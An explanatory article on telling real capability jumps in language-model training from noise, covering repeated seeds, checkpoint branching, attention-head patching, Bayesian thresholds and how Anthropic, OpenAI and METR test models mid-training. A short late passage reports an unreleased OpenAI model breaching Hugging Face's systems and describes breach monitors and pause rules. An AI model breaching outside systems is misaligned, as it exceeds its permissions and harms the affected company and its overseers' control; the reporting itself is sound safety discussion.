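A developer who notices a jump should make the training log one of the first things they read, but timing alone is weak evidence of a cause. In a run with 29 intervals between checkpoints and three well-separated scheduled changes, 9 of the intervals contain a change or are next to one that does, so a jump at a random interval would fall on one of those 9 31% of the time.

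To test whether a change in the training setup caused the jump, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before the change and continue training twice, once with the change and once without. If the learning rate and the data mix changed together, two more branches with one change each can separate their effects. A jump that also appears in the branch with neither change needs another explanation.

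## Repeat the training run and look inside the model

Branching from a checkpoint can show what caused a jump in one run. But a new run with different starting weights might jump at another point or not at all, so a claim about a training recipe needs repeated runs. These are expensive, and the most detailed evidence on how much runs differ comes from small models.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

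Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the design behind most language models, on two tasks. In the addition task, the models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on adding 40-digit numbers. In the counting task, they were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on producing 60. At each model size, the researchers trained 200 models on addition and 250 on counting, changing only the random seed.

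At many sizes, the results were bimodal. Some runs failed almost completely on the longer problems, others did well, and few fell in between. If a developer trains one model per size, the curve jumps where one model comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one, and looks smooth where both come from the same cluster.

In the counting task, seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve and seed 205 the straightest. These are the extremes of 250 curves, so neither shows what usually happens. The same seed number gives unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is a set of separate random draws, one per size.

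For addition, the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose gradually with model size, but the most common score jumped when successes began to outnumber failures. However, successful runs did appear suddenly when the models went from two layers to three, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity the task requires. Real thresholds can therefore exist, but a single-run curve may jump at a much larger size than the threshold.

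Separating the chance of success from the quality of successful runs also helps explain curves that fall. If a share $q$ of runs succeed, with an average score of $\mu_1$, and the rest average $\mu_0$, the overall average is

$$\bar y = q\mu_1 + (1-q)\mu_0.$$

Suppose failed runs score zero. If the share of successful runs, $q$, falls from .8 to .5 while their average score, $\mu_1$, rises from 85% to 90%, the overall average drops from 68% to 45%. Similarly, in the counting task, the overall average fell and then recovered as the models became wider, while the average among successful runs kept rising.

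The addition runs still formed two clusters when the researchers used a measure with no pass mark. They took the model's loss (its prediction error) on the worst token in each answer and averaged it over answers. All-or-nothing scoring alone therefore does not explain the clusters.

### Reinitialised models on MMLU

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training all the weights on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random reinitialisations for each mix, although an appendix gives 20 for some of the experiments on the larger model.

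When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around the guessing rate or better. The larger model consistently reached that level at 10%.

For the 10% mix, the researchers ran Hartigan's dip test on the MMLU loss, a continuous measure, and got a p-value below .001. The test measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. The loss on the training data had only one peak, so the clusters were not simply due to some models training worse overall.

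A model that scores near zero, far below the guessing rate, probably isn't giving valid answers. The two clusters therefore mainly separate models that had relearned the answer format from those that hadn't. This difference in behaviour is real, but it is weak evidence that models gain knowledge or reasoning in the same all-or-nothing way.

All the reinitialised models also shared most of their pretrained weights, so the experiment leaves out much of the randomness in a full training run. It could understate the differences between independent runs, or create a split that full training would not. The addition and counting models were trained from scratch, but they were tiny and learned narrow tasks. Researchers don't yet know whether large language models often have bimodal outcomes.

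### A clean jump without a threshold

Suppose models of five sizes learn a skill with probabilities of .1, .3, .5, .7 and .9. The chance of success rises by the same amount at each step, so no size is a threshold. A developer who trains one model per size could see any of these results:

| What the curve shows | Probability |
|---|---|
| One jump, between the first and second sizes | 8.5% |
| One jump, between the second and third | 19.8% |
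| One jump, between the third and fourth | 19.8% |
| One jump, between the fourth and fifth | 8.5% |
| A larger model fails after a smaller one succeeded | 41.4% |
| All succeed or all fail | 1.9% |

The first four rows add up to 57%, so more than half the time the developer sees every model fail up to some size and every larger model succeed. If a second developer repeats the experiment and also gets a clean jump, the two jumps will be in the same place only 29% of the time.

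This differs from item sampling noise, where the gain might disappear on new questions. Here, each successful model has the skill and would pass a test with a million new items. Luck affects only where the jump occurs, and adding more items can't reveal that.

Repeated runs can. To distinguish success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the number of runs needed at each size is about

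$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}}{p_2-p_1}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. For .3 and .7, this gives about 24 runs per size. For neighbouring sizes with rates of .3 and .5, it gives more than 90, which is why a study of gradual change needs hundreds of seeds.

Disproving a fixed threshold may take only a few training runs, because one success below the supposed threshold or one failure above it is enough. If 30% of runs succeed at a given model size, five runs have an 83% chance of including at least one success. A developer with a small budget should therefore repeat the runs on either side of the jump first, instead of adding one run at every size.

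### Stable averages and unstable skills

The Pythia models provide a less artificial test. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to the original one at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was largely stable, with similar accuracy curves across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and in both the loss had spiked during training.

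These results don't necessarily conflict with the two clusters, because the researchers tracked scores over whole tests, which can stay stable while individual answers vary. They compared the runs' answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Late in training, kappa was about 0.5, so runs with similar scores often got different questions right.

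Their method for finding outliers could also miss clusters. The method flagged a run when the run's accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. If eight of ten runs succeeded equally well and two failed equally badly, the failures would be only 1.9 standard deviations below the average. Developers should therefore plot every run instead of relying on an average and a standard deviation.

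Larger models aren't always stable either. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds. Accuracy was relatively stable on HellaSwag but varied greatly on many other tests, even when every run used the data in the same order.

Repeated runs can also show that an odd feature of a curve is real. *Copying Before Suppression* reports that accuracy fell below the 50% guessing rate in all nine of the 160-million-parameter Pythia runs tested. Accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7%, but one run fell to 14.7% and another only to 36.3%. The training recipe therefore reliably produces the dip, though its depth depends partly on the seed.

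### Gains at random times

Baherwani and colleagues used the same ten Pythia runs at each size to find out when individual abilities appeared. Their prompt that counts from 1 to 9 and starts again tests copying, because the model has to finish a string it has already seen. They also used one prompt each to test whether the models could repeat a word seen earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

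The gains on these tasks were also abrupt and came at different times in different runs. Larger models learned earlier on average and failed less often. All ten runs at 160 million parameters learned the copying task, but with so few runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%.

Random timing offers one explanation for a chance of success that rises gradually with size. Suppose a model is equally likely to acquire a skill at every training step, and the average wait is $T$ steps. The chance that it has the skill by step $t$ is

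$$1-e^{-t/T}.$$

If the average wait for the skill is four times as long as a Pythia run, 22% of runs will have it by the end. If the wait is as long as the run, 63% will, and if it is half as long, 86% will. The skill appears abruptly in each run that learns it, but the share of runs that learn it rises smoothly as larger models learn faster.

On this account, some of the failed models would succeed with more training, which a developer could check by training them for longer. Too little training is less likely to explain the failures on long addition and counting problems, because Zhao and colleagues trained those models until their performance on the training data had converged.

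### Moving attention patterns back in time

Repeated runs show how reliably a gain appears, but not what changed inside the model. Baherwani and colleagues investigated this with activation patching, copying part of one model's internal activity into another and measuring the effect on the second model's answer.

They copied the patterns of attention heads, the components that let a transformer use information from earlier tokens. For each token, a head gives weights to the tokens so far, then takes a weighted sum of their information. If $S$ is the table of weights and $V$ contains the information, the head's output is $SV$.

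The researchers ran the same prompt through the last checkpoint before the jump and the first one after it. They then reran the earlier model, replacing one head's attention weights $S$ with the later model's $S'$, so that the head's output became $S'V$. Everything else still came from the earlier model's parameters. They repeated this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the right answer.

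Replacing the top 16 attention heads together restored most of the later model's performance. In the copying task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token, and another to the token to copy. The earlier checkpoint could already do much of the remaining computation, but it attended to the wrong tokens.

Evidence from patching doesn't depend on the shape of the score curve. A lucky choice of test items or a strict pass mark could make a curve jump, but neither explains why changing a model's attention patterns changes its answer. But developers still need to test later checkpoints to see whether a gain lasted, because even a temporary swing between checkpoints has an internal cause that patching could find.

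The experiment also provides little evidence about broad abilities, because each result is based on a single prompt. A model that continues one list correctly may still fail on others.

The choice of heads is another weakness. The researchers picked the 16 heads from well over a hundred candidates by their effect on the prompt, then measured their combined effect on the same prompt. They had also removed heads whose attention to the first token increased at every position, because such heads often have no clear role in the task. The result shows that these heads matter for this prompt, but not that they are responsible for the ability in general.

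A check on other copying prompts partly answers this. In the 410-million-parameter models, the top 16 heads for one prompt shared an average of six with the top 16 for another, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. But in one of the seven runs, the two sets shared only two. A stronger test would be to choose the heads on one set of prompts, patch them on another, and compare the effect with that of patching 16 randomly chosen heads.

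Baherwani and colleagues avoided the problem in a separate experiment where they knew the right attention pattern in advance. Small transformers had to calculate each output bit from a few particular input bits. Normally the loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops, whose order and timing depended on the seed. When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the right pattern from the start, the models learned smoothly and almost at once. The difficulty of finding the pattern had therefore held them back on this task.

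### What induction heads taught researchers

Evidence of this kind goes back to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which studied induction heads. If a text contains A followed by B and later contains A again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to write B next. The researchers suspected that these heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text.

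They measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error. Induction heads formed during the same period. The growth did not coincide with a scheduled change in training, and it also appeared when the researchers trained some small models on different data.

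Two changes that happen together could still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the model design. An induction head normally needs two layers, because an earlier head must first record which token came before each position. The researchers let each head mix information about neighbouring tokens, which made one layer enough. One-layer models then gained the in-context learning they had lacked, and deeper models gained it earlier in training. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

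The evidence for large models was weaker because the researchers had no removal experiments for their full-scale models and only 15 checkpoints from each training run. They warned that with so few checkpoints, two changes are more likely to seem simultaneous by chance.

Later work made the theory more specific. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also linked a sudden fall in loss to the formation of induction heads, and used removal experiments across checkpoints to separate their contribution from that of earlier-layer heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues derived that, in a simplified model, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length. Testing a rule like this on new runs gives better evidence than explaining a jump after seeing it.

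A sudden gain in performance doesn't require a sudden change in any one component. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. Finding only gradual internal change therefore doesn't show that the jump in behaviour is false. Barez and colleagues also warn that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs is retrospective, because researchers usually study the finished mechanism before looking for traces of it in older checkpoints.

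### When a large run is too expensive to repeat

Few developers can afford even a second run of their largest model. Partly for this reason, Heineman and colleagues proposed estimating noise from the variation among a single run's last checkpoints. This is useful for ordinary noise, but it can't reveal whether repeated runs would fall into two clusters, with some learning a skill and others not. A model that never learned the skill may score close to zero at every late checkpoint, with almost no variation.

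Smaller models are a better guide to the chance of success. With ten runs at each of several smaller sizes, a developer can estimate the share of runs that succeed and the scores of those runs, then extrapolate each separately. The forecast can still be wrong if the large model crosses a capacity threshold or uses a different training recipe.

Barez and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes small models on the target task, which makes the ability to do the task appear in less capable models than usual. Researchers measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data and used the relationship to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

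The developer can repeat part of the large run itself by branching from a checkpoint. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends saving the full training state, including the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the position in the data order. The developer can then change one source of randomness per branch, such as the order of the remaining data. On a 143,000-step run, a branch covering the 5,000 steps on either side of a jump takes about 7% of the original training compute, so ten branches take less compute than one new run.

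If all ten branches jump at about the same step, the model was probably already on course for the gain when they split. If some jump much later or never, luck after the split matters. But branches can't measure the luck that came before it. For an outcome $Y$ and a training state $S$ at the split, the total variance between independent runs is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S])+\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid S)].$$

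Branches from one checkpoint provide information only about the second term. Suppose half of all runs reach the split with a 90% chance of learning a skill, and the other half with a 10% chance. The recipe succeeds half the time overall, but about nine out of ten branches from a checkpoint in the first group will succeed. In this example, only 36% of the variance between runs arises after the split.

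Splitting a run earlier captures more of the variation between independent runs. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that models disagreed less in their predictions the more training they had shared, and that the decline followed a power law. Differences between late branches therefore understate the differences between independent runs.

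The result can also depend heavily on the checkpoint. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie et al., 2026) made a tiny change to the weights of a 77-million-parameter model, then continued training the original and altered versions on identical data. After a change at step 2,000, the two versions gave different answers to 28 of 200 questions from PIQA, a test of physical common sense, although both scored 56.0%. After a change at step 4,000, they gave the same answer to every question.

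The most sensitive checkpoints came at different steps in other runs, so a developer should branch from several points before the jump. The effect was much smaller in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where similar changes altered only about 2% of its top predictions.

Saving checkpoints more often is the least resource-intensive option. Pythia's checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a rise that looks instantaneous may have taken hundreds of steps. Baherwani and colleagues tested for new abilities every ten steps in some of their own training runs. A developer who notices a jump after training can return to the last full training state saved before it and replay the interval with the same data, saving more often. Replaying a 1,000-step interval takes less than 1% of the compute of a full Pythia run.

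The replay may not match the original run exactly, because small numerical differences can grow, so the developer should check that it reproduces its scores. If it does, the extra checkpoints show how long the rise took and provide closer pairs for patching. They still come from a single run, so they can't show how often the recipe would produce the gain.

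## Put the evidence together: one curve worked from start to finish

Suppose a developer saves 30 checkpoints during one training run and tests each on the same 1,000 items. The score stays near 40% up to checkpoint 18, then reaches 46% at checkpoint 19. Compared with checkpoint 18, 110 items change from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong. The scores of the first 17 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The developer tracks 20 tests and chose this one because its score rose.

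### From two checkpoints to a lasting step

The narrowest claim is that checkpoint 19 does better on this kind of item than checkpoint 18. The gain is 6.0 points, and its paired standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{110+50-60^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 1.25 \text{ points}.$$

The gain is therefore 4.8 standard errors. If each of the 160 changed items were equally likely to change in either direction, they would split this unevenly less than once in 100,000 tries. The result stays significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 580 steps on the 20 curves. If the items are independent, the two checkpoints really differ.

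The two scores could differ only because of noise between checkpoints. With 1.5 points of independent noise at each checkpoint, the difference between neighbours has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the rise is 2.8 standard deviations. The p-value would be about .002 for a step chosen in advance, but correcting for 29 possible locations raises it to about .07. If the other 19 tests are equally noisy, chance would produce about 1.4 rises this large across all 20. A developer who stopped at checkpoint 19 would have no good evidence of a lasting step.

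Twenty tests is a small number by current standards. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, drew on scores from 212 benchmarks when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. If an evaluator tested each of 212 benchmarks at the 5% level and the model had not changed, about 11 would still show a significant change.

The next five checkpoints in the invented run remove most of the doubt. Checkpoints 20 to 24 average 45.5%, compared with 40.0% for checkpoints 13 to 17. The difference of 5.5 points is 5.8 times its standard error of 0.95. This comparison needs no correction for the search, because it leaves out the two checkpoints that formed the rise.

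Steady learning explains the gap poorly. The midpoints of the two groups are seven checkpoints apart, so a steady climb would have to gain about 0.8 points per checkpoint to produce the gap. At that rate, the score would have risen by 13 points over the first 18 checkpoints, but it stayed flat. The noise is too large to tell whether the rise took one, two or three checkpoint intervals.

The noise estimate comes from 17 checkpoints, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 1.1 to 2.3 points. Even at 2.3 points, the lasting gain would be 3.8 standard errors.

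Suppose instead that the noise has a correlation of .5 between neighbours, which halves with each further checkpoint. The total amount of noise is the same, but the results change in opposite directions:

| | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from checkpoint 18 to 19, in standard deviations | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Its p-value after correction for 29 locations | .07 | .001 |
| Rises this large expected by chance on 20 tests | 1.4 | 0.02 |
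| Gain from checkpoints 13–17 to 20–24, in standard errors | 5.8 | 4.0 |

With correlated noise, a sudden rise is more surprising and a lasting difference less so.

The 4.0 in the bottom row is also slightly too high. If the whole rise at checkpoint 19 were luck, part of that luck would carry over into the neighboring checkpoints and add about 1.2 points to the later comparison. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 3.2 standard errors, with a p-value of about .0007. The evidence for a lasting step therefore holds under either assumption about the noise.

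The developer should report the step as 5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 7.4 if the noise is independent. The original estimate of 6.0 points came from the search, so luck probably inflated it.

### From one run to the recipe

A lasting step in the score could still come from the scoring or the setup. Suppose the developer regrades every saved output with one grader and the step remains. The training log shows no change in the data or learning rate near checkpoint 19. On 1,000 new items, the later checkpoints beat the earlier ones by a similar margin, so leaked test items are an unlikely explanation. The developer can then say that the model gained an ability during this run, at least as this test measures it.

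The developer trains four more models with new seeds to find out whether the recipe reliably produces the gain. Two of them show the step at some point, bringing the total to three runs out of five. The exact 95% confidence interval for the rate at which runs show the step is about 15% to 95%.

Even that range is slightly too favourable. The developer repeated the recipe only because the original run had jumped, so that run was certain to count as a success. The four new runs alone give a fairer estimate of 50%, with an interval of about 7% to 93%. They show that the step can recur but doesn't always, and almost nothing more about how often it appears.

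### How the starting probability changes the verdict

As with the coin from somebody's pocket, the probability that a jump is real also depends on how common real jumps are. Go back to the moment when checkpoint 19 came in, and suppose that the developer had chosen this one test in advance. Compare a flat curve with one that contains a real 5-point step somewhere. With independent noise, the largest rise falls between 5.5 and 6.5 points on about 10% of flat curves and 22% of curves with the step. Bayes' rule gives

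$$\text{odds of a real step after the rise} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{.22}{.10}.$$

The rise therefore only a little more than doubles the odds:

| Probability of a real step before the rise | Probability after it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 69% |

A developer could estimate the starting probability from past runs by counting how many similar curves contained a lasting step. If one in fifty did, a 6-point rise is still probably noise. If the next smaller model has already gained the ability, a starting probability of 50% may be more reasonable, and the same rise then makes a real step more likely than not.

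Searching 20 tests weakens the evidence further. If one of the 20 curves contained a real 5-point step, the largest rise among them would usually be bigger than 6 points. The ratio then falls to about 0.8, so finding a largest rise of 6 points would slightly lower the odds that any of the curves contained such a step.

The later checkpoints matter far more than the starting probability. Even with correlated noise, the original rise and the five-checkpoint comparison on the preselected test together multiply the odds by roughly 10,000, enough to take a sceptic from 2% to above 99%. That factor assumes the noise is normally distributed far into the tails, but even a factor of 1,000 would bring the sceptic to about 95%. At that point, a faulty grader or an unnoticed change in the setup is a more serious worry than chance.

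### Set the threshold by the cost of each error

People can agree on the probability of a real step and still disagree about what to do. Let $C_F$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of missing a real gain. Acting has the lower expected cost when the probability of a real gain is above

$$\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

A false claim of emergence may mislead everyone who builds on it, while waiting for more data usually only delays a true one. If a false claim is 19 times as bad as a delayed true one, the researcher needs a probability of at least 95% before claiming emergence. None of the starting probabilities in the table leads to a probability that high at checkpoint 19. After checkpoint 24, the researcher could claim a lasting step in this run, but not that the recipe usually produces one. Five successes in five new runs would be reasonable evidence for that, because a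 recipe that works half the time would succeed in all five only about 3% of the time.

For a developer watching for a dangerous ability, missing a real gain may be much worse than running an unnecessary retest. If it is 30 times as bad, about a 3% chance of a real gain is enough to justify retesting. A developer who started at 2% would not have retested before checkpoint 19, but the rise brings the probability to 4%, which justifies a retest.

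The threshold strongly affects how often the developer catches a real gain. Suppose the test has the same 1.5 points of independent noise and the model gains a real 5 points in one step. If the developer retested after any rise above 3.5 points, they would catch the step 76% of the time but run about 1.5 needless retests per flat run. Raising the threshold to 6.2 points would cut false alarms to one flat run in twenty, but the developer would catch the step only 29% of the time.

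The retest should include new checkpoints as well as new items, since only later checkpoints can show whether the gain lasts. The developer can save the next few checkpoints closer together and test each one immediately to see whether the score keeps climbing.

The developer should set a separate threshold for each response and require stronger evidence for stronger responses, since a retest may take a few hours of computing, while pausing a large training run can delay it by weeks. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, similarly starts with preliminary tests that need few resources and sets pre-hazard thresholds below the hazardous ones.

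### How developers test models during training

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. The company then extended the three-month interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A longer interval gives each test more power, but a sudden gain can go unnoticed for longer.

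The early policy also called for a safety buffer, so that a model passing its tests would stay below the danger level even after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that its methods could not confidently predict such a buffer, but considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That reasoning fails if an ability jumps. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models.

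Anthropic's current procedure, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, is generally to test several snapshots, or checkpoints, during training. The company bases the final decision on the version it plans to release and on the trend leading up to it. Using the trend is sensible because the decision then depends less on a single checkpoint that may have scored high or low by chance.

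But snapshots can also differ in whether they refuse dangerous requests. On some biology tests, Anthropic used scores from an earlier version without safety training, because refusals would have made the model look less capable. A curve that mixed the two kinds of snapshot could fall suddenly when safety training began, even if the model still had the ability.

The biology results also show that a score near a threshold can be weak evidence. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a separate virology test with images, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with an old version of the software that runs the test. After Anthropic updated the software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Since the update reversed their order, a gap of 3 or 4 points is weak evidence of a real difference between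 models.

Anthropic did not rely on these scores alone. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. The company had already treated earlier, generally less capable models as if they could, so it did the same for Mythos 5.1 and applied the matching safeguards. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version with reduced safety training scored in the range linked to a risk threshold. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and appeared saturated, meaning scores were too close to the top to separate models.

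When it's unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, assuming that it has is a reasonable way to avoid a serious miss, but it can leave less evidence about when an ability appeared. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the necessary safeguards are already in place. Researchers studying emergence therefore shouldn't use the date a company adopted safeguards as the date the model gained the ability.

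OpenAI acted on an even earlier signal in August 2026. Its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets a "Critical" level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model at that level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. After a few days of preliminary tests on an upcoming model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, but continued testing the model.

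"Cannot rule out" is the right standard when missing a real ability could be very harmful. It is a much weaker claim than a finding that the model has the ability, and reports of the episode should distinguish the two.

In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The signs from Astra were only part of the reason. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

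OpenAI now applies a similar rule to suspicious behaviour during training and testing. When an automated monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. These alerts respond to a model's behaviour rather than a jump in its score, but the rule reflects the same judgement that a brief needless pause does less harm than a missed breach.

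Outside evaluators often have much less data than the developer. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. If each task counted as a pass or fail and the model passed half of them, the 95% interval would be about ±16 percentage points, so 38 tasks alone could not rule out a sizeable departure from the trend. METR also had a small amount of supporting evidence from Anthropic.

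In its later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a "substantial step" above an earlier model on tasks whose results a program or person can verify. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, in which models try to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. METR tested an early snapshot, so its results may not exactly reflect what the released model can do.

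Developers may also start using smoother measures to decide when to run extra checks. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity has no pass mark that could create a jump. But it averages over all kinds of text, so it could improve smoothly while one dangerous ability appeared suddenly. It is therefore better for deciding when to test particular abilities than for replacing those tests.

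### What a report of a jump should state

- Whether the claim concerns two checkpoints, one training run or the recipe, and whether the developer defined a jump before seeing the curve.
- How many tests, metrics, prompts and checkpoints the developer examined, including those that showed nothing.
- The number of items, with counts of those newly right and newly wrong.
- The size of the checkpoint noise, how the developer estimated it, and whether it carries over between checkpoints.
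- The p-value after correction for the search, and the size of the gain in data that played no part in the search, with a confidence interval.
- The prompt, tools and grader at each checkpoint, any change in training near the jump, and the curve under a second metric.
- How many repeated runs showed the jump, with the run that prompted the search listed separately.
- For a safety decision, the probability at which the developer would retest, add safeguards or pause, and the costs behind each threshold.
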